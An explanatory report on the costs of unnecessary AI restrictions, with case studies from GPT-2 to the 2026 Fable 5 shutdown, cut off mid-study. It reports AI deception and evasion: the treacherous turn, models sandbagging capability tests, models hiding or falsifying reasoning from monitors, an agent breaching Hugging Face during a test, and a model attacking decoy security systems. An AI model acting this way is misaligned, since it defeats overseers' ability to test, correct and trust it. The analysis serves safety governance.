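# The cost of false alarms when AI is restricted before it misbehaves

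## What is a false alarm when AI is restricted before it misbehaves?

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, a false alarm is a warning or restriction aimed at a harm that would not have happened even without it. A restriction is any limit on an AI system's development, release, use or access, from a filter that refuses some requests to a full pause in building new systems. AI companies place most of these limits on their own products voluntarily, though a few jurisdictions, including California, have begun to write parts of the practice into law. Many limits take effect before a system has done anything wrong, because of what it can do or what it is about to control. Some will turn out to have been unnecessary, and in the meantime users go without a useful tool and developers lose time and money. The opposite error is a miss, which is a failure to restrict a system before it causes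 harm.

### Why restrict a system that has done nothing wrong

Makers of most products can respond to problems as they appear, but this approach could fail with a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Suppose such a system can work out that its developers would retrain it or switch it off if they knew its aims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that revealing those aims early would defeat them, so the system would appear aligned until human intervention had become difficult or impossible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the point at which it stops behaving well the "treacherous turn". If that is right, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because a harmless system and a dangerous one waiting to act would have the same record.

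The evidence for this is partial. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US government research program on hidden flaws in AI models, describes a search for treacherous turns in agents that learned by trial and error. None arose naturally, although the evaluators could easily plant similar behavior by tampering with the training data. Researchers have seen parts of the pattern in laboratories. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that some models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use. How often these behaviors would combine in a working system is a guess. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that experts disagree on whether people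 would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control.

A simpler reason for acting early is that people can misuse even an obedient system, whatever its aims. If it can write working cyberattacks, its good behavior doesn't protect people from a criminal who gets around its refusals.

Both worries lead to rules that apply before any misbehavior. A capability trigger restricts a system once it can do something dangerous, whether or not it has done so. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, calls such abilities tripwires. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company safety policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, labels one of its cybersecurity thresholds "Critical". A model reaches it by either finding unknown flaws in many well-defended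 critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help, or planning and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model was the first to meet this threshold.

A position trigger restricts a system once it holds access, permissions or a role that would let it do serious harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has something close to one, a threshold for systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge. In the near term, the company expects this to apply mostly inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tested. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide position into a system's job and setting,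 the tools and resources it can reach, and the actions its operators authorize. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control once something sets it off, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. A position trigger is meant to restrict the system before that happens.

These rules will produce false alarms because of how they are designed. Bengio and colleagues say a loss of control would require three things: the capability, a propensity to use it against human intentions, and a setting that allows serious damage. Capability triggers check for the capability and position triggers for the setting. Because neither checks for the propensity, which is hard to observe in a system that may recognize a test, both will sometimes stop a system that would never have hurt anyone.

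A more direct rule would state how much risk is tolerable. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds. They still advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions.

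### The four outcomes

In a hypothetical case, a power company wants to put an AI system called Linden in charge of the software that runs a regional electricity grid. Linden repairs faults in minutes, and in tests it can also break into well-defended computer systems without help. A regulator is considering a rule requiring a human engineer to approve every change Linden makes to the grid's controls. The outcome depends on whether the rule takes effect and whether Linden would have caused a blackout without it.

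| | Linden would have caused a blackout | Linden would not have caused a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | Harm prevented: an engineer rejects the fatal change. Repairs are slow, and the lights stay on. | False alarm: engineers check every change for years. Repairs are slow, and there was no blackout to prevent. |
| No rule | Miss: Linden makes the change at night and the region loses power. | Sound permission: repairs take minutes and nothing goes wrong. |

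Both cells of the upper row include slow repairs, because customers bear them whether or not the rule prevents anything. These are the forgone benefits, meaning what people would have gained from an AI system while it was withheld or limited. A miss can also happen when a rule exists but takes effect a month too late.

In this scheme, "dangerous" refers to what would have happened without the restriction and with everything else unchanged. If the grid had a mechanical breaker that would have stopped any blackout, the approval rule was a false alarm even if Linden was misaligned. The table also treats restriction as all or nothing, although restrictions vary in scope. If only one type of change could have caused the blackout, a rule covering every type was necessary for that one and excessive for the others. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes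 these faults when it warns that precautions may prove "infeasible, disproportionate, or unnecessary".

A false warning and an unneeded restriction are both false alarms, but they harm different people. If an engineer publicly predicts that Linden will black out the region within a year, the regulator ignores the prediction, and no blackout happens, the engineer loses credibility but customers are unaffected. If the regulator instead imposes the approval rule without any public prediction, the rule harms customers and the developer, and no forecaster loses credibility.

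The two costs can affect each other. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) catalogs ways that control over AI can fail. One is a mistaken intervention that erodes trust among the people and systems responsible for control, making later justified interventions less likely to be made or obeyed. This hazard was identified by analysis, and the paper gives no measured frequency for it. Stix and colleagues worry that without an agreed definition of "loss of control", people will raise false alarms over events that fall well short of it.

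An unnecessary restriction is also different from a bad decision. If the best evidence gives Linden a one-in-ten chance of causing a ruinous blackout, and the burden of the approval rule is small by comparison, imposing the rule is reasonable even though it will turn out to be a false alarm nine times in ten. (The chance of harm above which a restriction is worth imposing is called the break-even probability.) The decision would be bad if the regulator had misread the test results or passed over a less burdensome rule that gave the same protection. It would still be bad if Linden then proved dangerous and the rule prevented a blackout. The number of false alarms is therefore a poor measure of how good the decisions are.

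### The kinds of restriction and who pays for them

From mildest to most severe, the main restrictions are these:

1. Filters check what users ask and what the system does, and refuse suspicious requests or send them to a weaker model. The cost falls on people with wrongly blocked requests, that is, harmless ones that the filter stops. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no obvious connection to security. Developers pay as well. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put the overhead of monitoring its models in research and training at roughly 20% of the computing power that it was monitoring.
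2. Vetted access reserves the risky functions for approved users. Everyone else with a good use for them goes without. For Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions, OpenAI planned to begin with a small group of testers and to extend access to more defenders afterward.
3. Delayed release costs the developer revenue and makes all prospective users wait. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks.
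4. Suspension withdraws a system already in use, and hurts most the people who have built their work around it. It is unavailable for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so the decision to release one is final.
5. A development pause stops the training of new systems. The developer bears the immediate cost, and future users receive whatever the research would have produced later than they otherwise would. After an agent of its own broke into another company's systems, OpenAI stopped one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards.

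The ranking is rough. A badly tuned filter that runs for years on a popular product could easily cost more than a two-week pause.

Company policies include the severe restrictions on the list less often than the mild ones. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include safeguards on deployment, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy included a commitment to pause. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The reasoning is that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace.

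These restrictions need not share a single trigger. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the 166 experts surveyed generally wanted separate thresholds for closer scrutiny, extra safeguards, a pause in development and permission to deploy. They also thought some thresholds should depend on a system's setting or autonomy, which need not involve measuring the model. A graduated scheme like this would make many false alarms less disruptive, though it would not prevent them.

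### The three grounds for restricting

The regulator in the Linden example acts on capability and position alone. It would have a second kind of ground if Linden had lied to its testers, and a third if Linden had already cut off a town. Only a restriction based on capability or position alone involves no evidence of misbehavior. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI acted on failures in testing when it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown high levels of deception.

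Real decisions often mix these grounds. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing its training in the summer of 2026. One was preliminary evidence that the first Astra model might reach the Critical threshold, which concerns only capability. The other was a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the breach to a different unreleased OpenAI model. Its agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, so the breach was a failure in testing that also harmed another company.

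Astra had no part in the breach. Afterward, OpenAI built decoy targets to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date but still limited its cyber functions. Judged by Astra's own conduct, this is close to a pure capability case, since the model did well on behavioral tests and was restricted for what it can do. Those results do not make the limits a false alarm, because they don't show what a malicious user might attempt, and they are weaker evidence if a model can tell that it is being tested.

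### The evidence dilemma

Waiting for failures in testing or harm in use would presumably reduce false alarms, since whoever imposed the restriction would know something about how the system behaves, but it would also mean acting later. Bengio and colleagues call this trade-off the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects accumulates slowly, so policymakers who act early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an older wording, in which early measures may turn out "ineffective or unnecessary" and delay may make mitigation impossible. Of these failings, only the unnecessary measure is a false alarm, because an ineffective measure against a real danger is a miss with the added burden of the restriction.

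The dilemma is harder when AI progresses quickly and systems can hide their aims well. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), says that if progress is extremely rapid and deception common, waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time to prepare. It also tells policymakers to consider the cost of preparing and the chance that the risk never materializes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects "observe and mitigate" for severe harms, but allows work on risks to be deferred if they depend on capabilities not expected soon, because progress does not usually come in large jumps. This compromise is reasonable if the jumps stay small.

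Evidence also depends on someone looking for it, so a policy of waiting for proof can delay that proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) draws on early research into the ozone hole and global warming, where scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their predictions prompted people to check. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, a blog post from the AI research group EleutherAI, expresses hope for a reliable early warning system for loss of control, which would let regulators intervene enough to stay safe without giving up more of AI's benefits than necessary.

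## Can anyone tell afterwards that a restriction was unnecessary?

The outcome alone almost never shows whether a restriction was necessary. Suppose the regulator imposes the approval rule on Linden, the AI system that runs the regional grid, and two years pass without a blackout. The result would be the same whether the rule kept Linden from causing a blackout or Linden was never going to cause one.

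The better a restriction works, the less anyone can learn from its record about whether it was necessary. Suppose the regulator starts with a 10% estimate that Linden, left alone, would cause a blackout within the year. If the rule stops every such blackout, the year will be quiet whether or not Linden is dangerous, so the estimate should stay at 10%. If the rule stops only 80% of them, the chance of a quiet year is 80% if Linden is dangerous and 100% if it is harmless. After a quiet year, the estimate then falls to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1), or about 8%. With no rule, the year would either bring the estimate to zero or end in a blackout.

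Misalignment makes this worse. The drop from 10% to 8% assumes that Linden proposes the same changes whether or not an engineer will read them. A system waiting for its treacherous turn would propose nothing harmful until the rule was lifted. The year would then pass without incident even if engineers would have missed some harmful changes, so the estimate should stay at 10%. Linden's good behavior would show only how it acts under the rule, and the regulator needs to know how it would act without it. Tests on a simulated grid without the rule would help only if Linden believed the grid was real.

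Bad behavior is more informative than good behavior about whether a restriction was needed. If an engineer rejects a change that would have cut power to the whole region, the regulator has strong evidence that the approval rule was worth having. Approval rules and filters leave a log of what they stopped, which people can review afterward, although some of the blocked actions would have had no effect. If a developer never releases a model, there is no log of the attacks people would have attempted with it. More severe restrictions therefore tend to be harder to judge in hindsight, and mistakes about them usually do more harm.

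### Evidence from outside the restriction

The restricted system's own record is nearly useless as evidence, so better evidence has to come from elsewhere. Sometimes another developer releases a comparable model to the public. If no harm follows, the restriction on the first model was probably unnecessary. This inference holds only if the second model is as capable as the first at the dangerous task, its safeguards are no stronger than the first would have had without the restriction, and attackers have had time to use it.

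Researchers can also test the assumption behind a restriction without waiting for harm. If a developer restricted a model for fear that it would help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work, a trial can measure whether untrained people do better at harmless laboratory work with such a model than without it. This is probably the cleanest method when the feared event is rare. Most years pass without a biological attack whatever AI companies do, so the absence of one is little evidence about whether a restriction was needed.

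Another test is whether weaker models that are already publicly available can do the same thing. If they can, restricting the stronger model protected little. That makes the restriction redundant, but it doesn't show that there was no danger. Criminals might have been using the weaker models all along, in which case the restriction failed to stop them.

Under these tests, a past restriction can get one of four verdicts. It was needed if the harm would have followed without it, and unneeded if no such harm was coming. It was early if the danger was real but would come only from later, more capable systems, in which case it was still a false alarm for the model the developer restricted. If the evidence fits more than one of these, the verdict is undecidable.

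### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write coherent paragraphs, which few people then expected of a machine. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed malicious uses that OpenAI could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a much smaller version. GPT-2 had not harmed anyone, and OpenAI restricted it only because of what it could do.

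The company called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model, but it wanted to limit how many organizations could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such models.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019: a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Staging partly solves the problem that an absence of harm under a restriction doesn't show whether the restriction was needed. Each release lifts part of the restriction, and the developer can look at what people do with one version before releasing the next.

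The evidence OpenAI received in those nine months was mixed. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged articles written with GPT-2 to be credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although some of the GPT-2 samples were hand-picked. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. But readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already in circulation, so the last step of the release seemed to add little danger.

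When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no cases of it. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

By then the restriction was also becoming less effective. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers released larger language models that autumn. For at least its last few months, the delay can hardly have protected anyone, and OpenAI did not claim that it did. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to provide a complete test case of staged release.

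Jack Clark, who helped write the announcement while at OpenAI, reviewed it in 2024 in *Import AI 375*. He wrote that every misuse on the list had come about, but mostly "with significantly better AI systems that came out far later", and with less effect than he had expected. The most disruptive use so far, he wrote, had been low-grade content produced for money, which was not on the list. He thinks part of the mistake was asking what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the technology. Few such organizations exist, and large-scale misuse came only with interfaces that anyone could use, like ChatGPT's.

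Clark also suspects that the restriction backfired. Some people built and published models of GPT-2's quality because OpenAI's secrecy annoyed them, and he guesses that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published the original. Nobody can check this, because we can't observe what would have happened if it had. His point about cost is firmer. No company could have held back a technology for long when its cost was falling as fast as GPT-2's. He cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and by his own rough calculation an equivalent would have cost about $250 five years later.

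OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was early. It described real uses of language models, but for GPT-2 itself the restriction was a false alarm. The evidence is unusually good because it comes from the same model rather than a rival's. OpenAI eventually gave GPT-2 to everyone, and the misuses came years later from other systems. The nine months of preparation are unlikely to be what kept the release harmless, since detection, the defense that OpenAI studied most closely, was about as unreliable in November as in August.

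### Claude Opus 4, 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Customers could still buy the model. The safeguards were meant to stop people from getting its help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and to make its parameters harder to steal. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* mentions, for example, new limits on the data that could leave Anthropic's network.

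Anthropic's announcement of new safeguards for Opus 4, quoted in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, called them a "precautionary and provisional action" and said that the company had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that requires them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at guiding people without a relevant background toward biological weapons, according to Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*. But TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* also quotes him as saying, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". The company felt only that the model was close enough to the danger that it could not rule the danger out.

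TIME added that Anthropic could return to the looser ASL-2 safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ones. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 at the same time because it was less capable. Sonnet 4's record therefore can't show whether Opus 4 would have been safe under ASL-2.

A proper test began within weeks. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks resembling the work of making a virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that half of them could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters turned off. The trial therefore compared something close to what Anthropic feared, a beginner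 with an unguarded model, with a beginner who has only a search engine.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) finished the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, which suggests no benefit, but nine successes in all are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half.

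The smaller results suggest some benefit. Active Site reports that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps, though the team calls this a trend rather than a significant effect. Among people who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with AI completed one of the more basic tasks, compared with 63% of those without. This was the only statistically significant difference among several comparisons, and one such result can easily turn up by chance.

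The results are very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%, a roughly fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. But on a test where everyone received the key scientific paper, the people with AI did no better than the others. Much of the advantage on the other tests may therefore have come from finding published knowledge, and a person can have that knowledge and still fail in the lab.

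This gap between answering questions and doing practical work is the reason for the trial. One of the people who ran it, writing for METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew how much that ability would help a beginner do the practical work. The post also observes that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, but the results appeared about nine months later, in February 2026, when the industry had moved on to newer models. The results of a careful trial will often be about models that have already been replaced.

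Hindsight also makes it easy to say, after a result like this, that everybody saw it coming. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, guarded against this by collecting predictions of the trial's results from 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They then asked how the results had changed those people's views of the risk. Few restrictions on AI come with a record of predictions like this, though having one would make later arguments about them much easier to resolve.

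The evidence doesn't settle whether Opus 4 was restricted too early, though it leans that way. The fear was about complete beginners, and the trial is evidence against the idea that models of that generation turned many of them into competent virologists. But it doesn't rule out that the models doubled beginners' chances of success. A trial ten times the size with the same success rates would have ruled out all but a small benefit, which would justify calling the restriction early. The trial also tested only beginners, and someone with a year or two of laboratory training might gain either more or less from the same model. Nor did it test the need for ASL-3's protections against theft, which matters because nobody can recall a stolen model once the thief finds a better way to use it.

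### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Anthropic's next big precaution was more severe. On April 7, 2026, it released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organizations because the model was so good at attacking computer systems. The group was to use it to find and repair flaws in important software as part of Project Glasswing. Tests by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute showed that the model could find flaws, build working attacks on its own and take over small, weakly defended simulated corporate networks. Some critics dismissed the warnings as marketing.

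The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes how AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, gave eight weaker models code that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. All eight, including a small open-weight model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a chunk of text, usually shorter than a word), spotted a serious flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. If a model that cheap can find the flaw, there seems little point in restricting Mythos Preview.

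The result is weaker than it sounds. AISLE handed the models the faulty piece of code, so they never had to search an entire operating system for it. A more serious problem is that most of them also reported a flaw in the repaired code. Only one model reliably recognized the repaired version as safe, and a second did so to a limited extent. Three others got it wrong every time and invented reasons why the flaw was still there. A model that reports flaws in safe code too may flag the faulty code without having recognized what is wrong with it. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, replies that this supports his view that the system for checking and sorting results matters more than the model inside it.

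The weaker models' results varied on another showcased flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD. One open-weight model worked out the entire published attack in a single run and proposed roughly the actual fix, while another missed the flaw. When the security company Vidoc ran its own replication with two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 found it in none. Both companies said Mythos Preview might still be better at building working attacks.

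Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. An attacker needs to do both. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Even a 3-month lead matters, because defenders measure the time to repair a flaw in days or weeks.

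The evidence on finding flaws looks more dramatic but is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organizations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a search on that scale with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the project, credited frontier models in general, including OpenAI's, with doing a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

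Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, allows a useful comparison because other AI tools had already examined its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it, and four of its other reports were mistaken. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes from all this that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage in this work was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

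Skeptics also applied the simplest form of the release-elsewhere test. They argued that Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview because OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched it on a range of cybersecurity tests, and no catastrophe followed.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were not equally capable. Some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Many of the tests were also too easy by then to show the difference, because both models scored near the maximum. The difference was clearer on harder tests. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months, while Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead. The two models' intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But in one of the UK institute's simulated networks, the April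 version completed the entire attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it.

Even if the models had been equals, GPT-5.5's uneventful release would be weaker evidence than it seems that restricting Mythos Preview was unnecessary. By June, when Epoch AI published its review, Anthropic's partners had been repairing software with Mythos Preview for two months, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort. Those repairs could have stopped attacks that GPT-5.5 would otherwise have made possible, so the restriction may partly explain the calm. Intrusions can also go unnoticed for months, and ordinary break-ins could rise steadily without amounting to a catastrophe.

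We can't determine whether restricting Mythos Preview was necessary, but the evidence leans toward yes. Anthropic was right about the ability it feared most, and the partners repaired many serious flaws that attackers could have used. Epoch AI expects that wide access to such abilities would force everyone to repair software much faster or suffer more successful attacks. But some of the repaired flaws might never have been attacked, and nobody can count the criminals who would have used the model in April. Anthropic's motive is not entirely clear either. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times heard from several people that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. If so, some of the delay would have happened without any safety concern, and caution was not responsible for all of the forgone benefits.

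### Cases still open

On September 30, 2026, Google followed Anthropic's example and limited its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, to vetted cybersecurity experts. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, the company did this so that hackers could not misuse the model. It also gave the US government early access and said it would gather testers' feedback before a wide release. A few months earlier, the government had briefly made Anthropic suspend its Fable and Mythos models.

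The wait ended after thirteen days, on October 13, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Part of the restriction remains. According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), vetted defenders get a version without the cybersecurity guardrails, while everyone else gets a version with them. Google says that the public version refuses requests for malicious code and, when it meets an obstacle, asks for human approval instead of looking for a way around it. Oberoi (2026) points out in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* that these are the company's own test results.

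Argon's public release is testing the model only with its guardrails on. A year without incidents would suggest that Google was right to release that version, but it would not show whether the guardrails were necessary, for the same reason that two quiet years don't clear Linden. Whether the thirteen days were worthwhile depends on what the testers found, and a published account of their findings would be better evidence than any later period without incidents. The delay was at least minor compared with the months of earlier delays to the model and the leadership shakeup at Google DeepMind that Reuters mentioned.

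A much larger case may be forming at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates there. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. One proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the companies permanently and sell only products built with them.

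These fears come from unnamed insiders, who know the models better than anyone outside does but have not published measurements that others could check. The sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If they are right, reading a model's reasoning, one of the few ways of checking such fears, would be less reliable.

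Permanent withholding would also remove the best test, since nobody could see what the public would have done with the model. Another company might eventually release something equally capable, as happened with GPT-2. Until then, the evidence would have to come from the companies' own use of their models, and some already has. An unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. That incident supports the insiders' fears about control, but it doesn't show that withholding works, because the model did its damage without being released. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

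## What was lost when a leading model was switched off for 19 days?

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its most capable public model three days after releasing it. When a company never releases a model, outsiders can only guess what they are missing, but people had already used this one, so researchers could compare users' work before, during and after the shutdown.

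### The order and the shutdown

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards to keep users from accessing the model's ability to attack computer systems. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards because the partners wanted that ability for defense.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US Commerce Department. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions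 of people". Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could do this, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop, a security news site. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

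The government eased the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations. *Anthropic restores access to its most powerful AI models* (Bove, 2026) counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies in that group. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a review of the national security concerns. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

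### Was the order a false alarm?

Anthropic argued from the start that the order protected nobody. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested Amazon's findings on other models, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it.

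Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion because it was losing the use of its best product and the finding cleared its safeguards of a serious failure. But it named the models, most of which other people can test. Some outside experts also reached a similar view, telling CyberScoop that nobody had shown a way to reach the dangerous new abilities that worried officials.

Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension. According to Anthropic, they also agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong, even though their own department had issued the order. Strong safeguards can still have an important gap.

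If Anthropic's tests are right, the order was a false alarm as a response to the Amazon findings, because weaker public models could do the same thing. It is harder to judge as a precaution against future ways around the safeguards. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and outsiders had got past one of them within days. Officials could reasonably worry that the next method would unlock more of the model's abilities, and tests of the first method can't rule that out. Anthropic wrote that someone would probably find a way to unlock a wide range of the model's cyber abilities eventually, though nobody had yet. The evidence leans toward a false alarm, but Fable 5's later record can't confirm this because the model came back with a stricter filter.

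The government's motive is also in dispute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models following U.S. government export ban*, recounts that President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its models were. If politics played a part, the case is a poor guide to how often safety rules misfire, but it is still useful for measuring costs because users lost the same model whatever the motive.

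### What happened to programmers' work

Because the order came from outside and affected every Fable 5 user at once, it created a natural experiment. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used it to measure what programmers lost. The data come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and propose changes to it. A change is "merged" when someone accepts it into a project. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line to each change naming the model that helped write it, so Hua could see who had used Fable 5 and when.

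Hua followed 297 developers who had credited Fable 5 with at least one change during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 developers who had credited Opus 4.8 that season but never Fable 5. The main outcome was the share of changes that merged within seven days.

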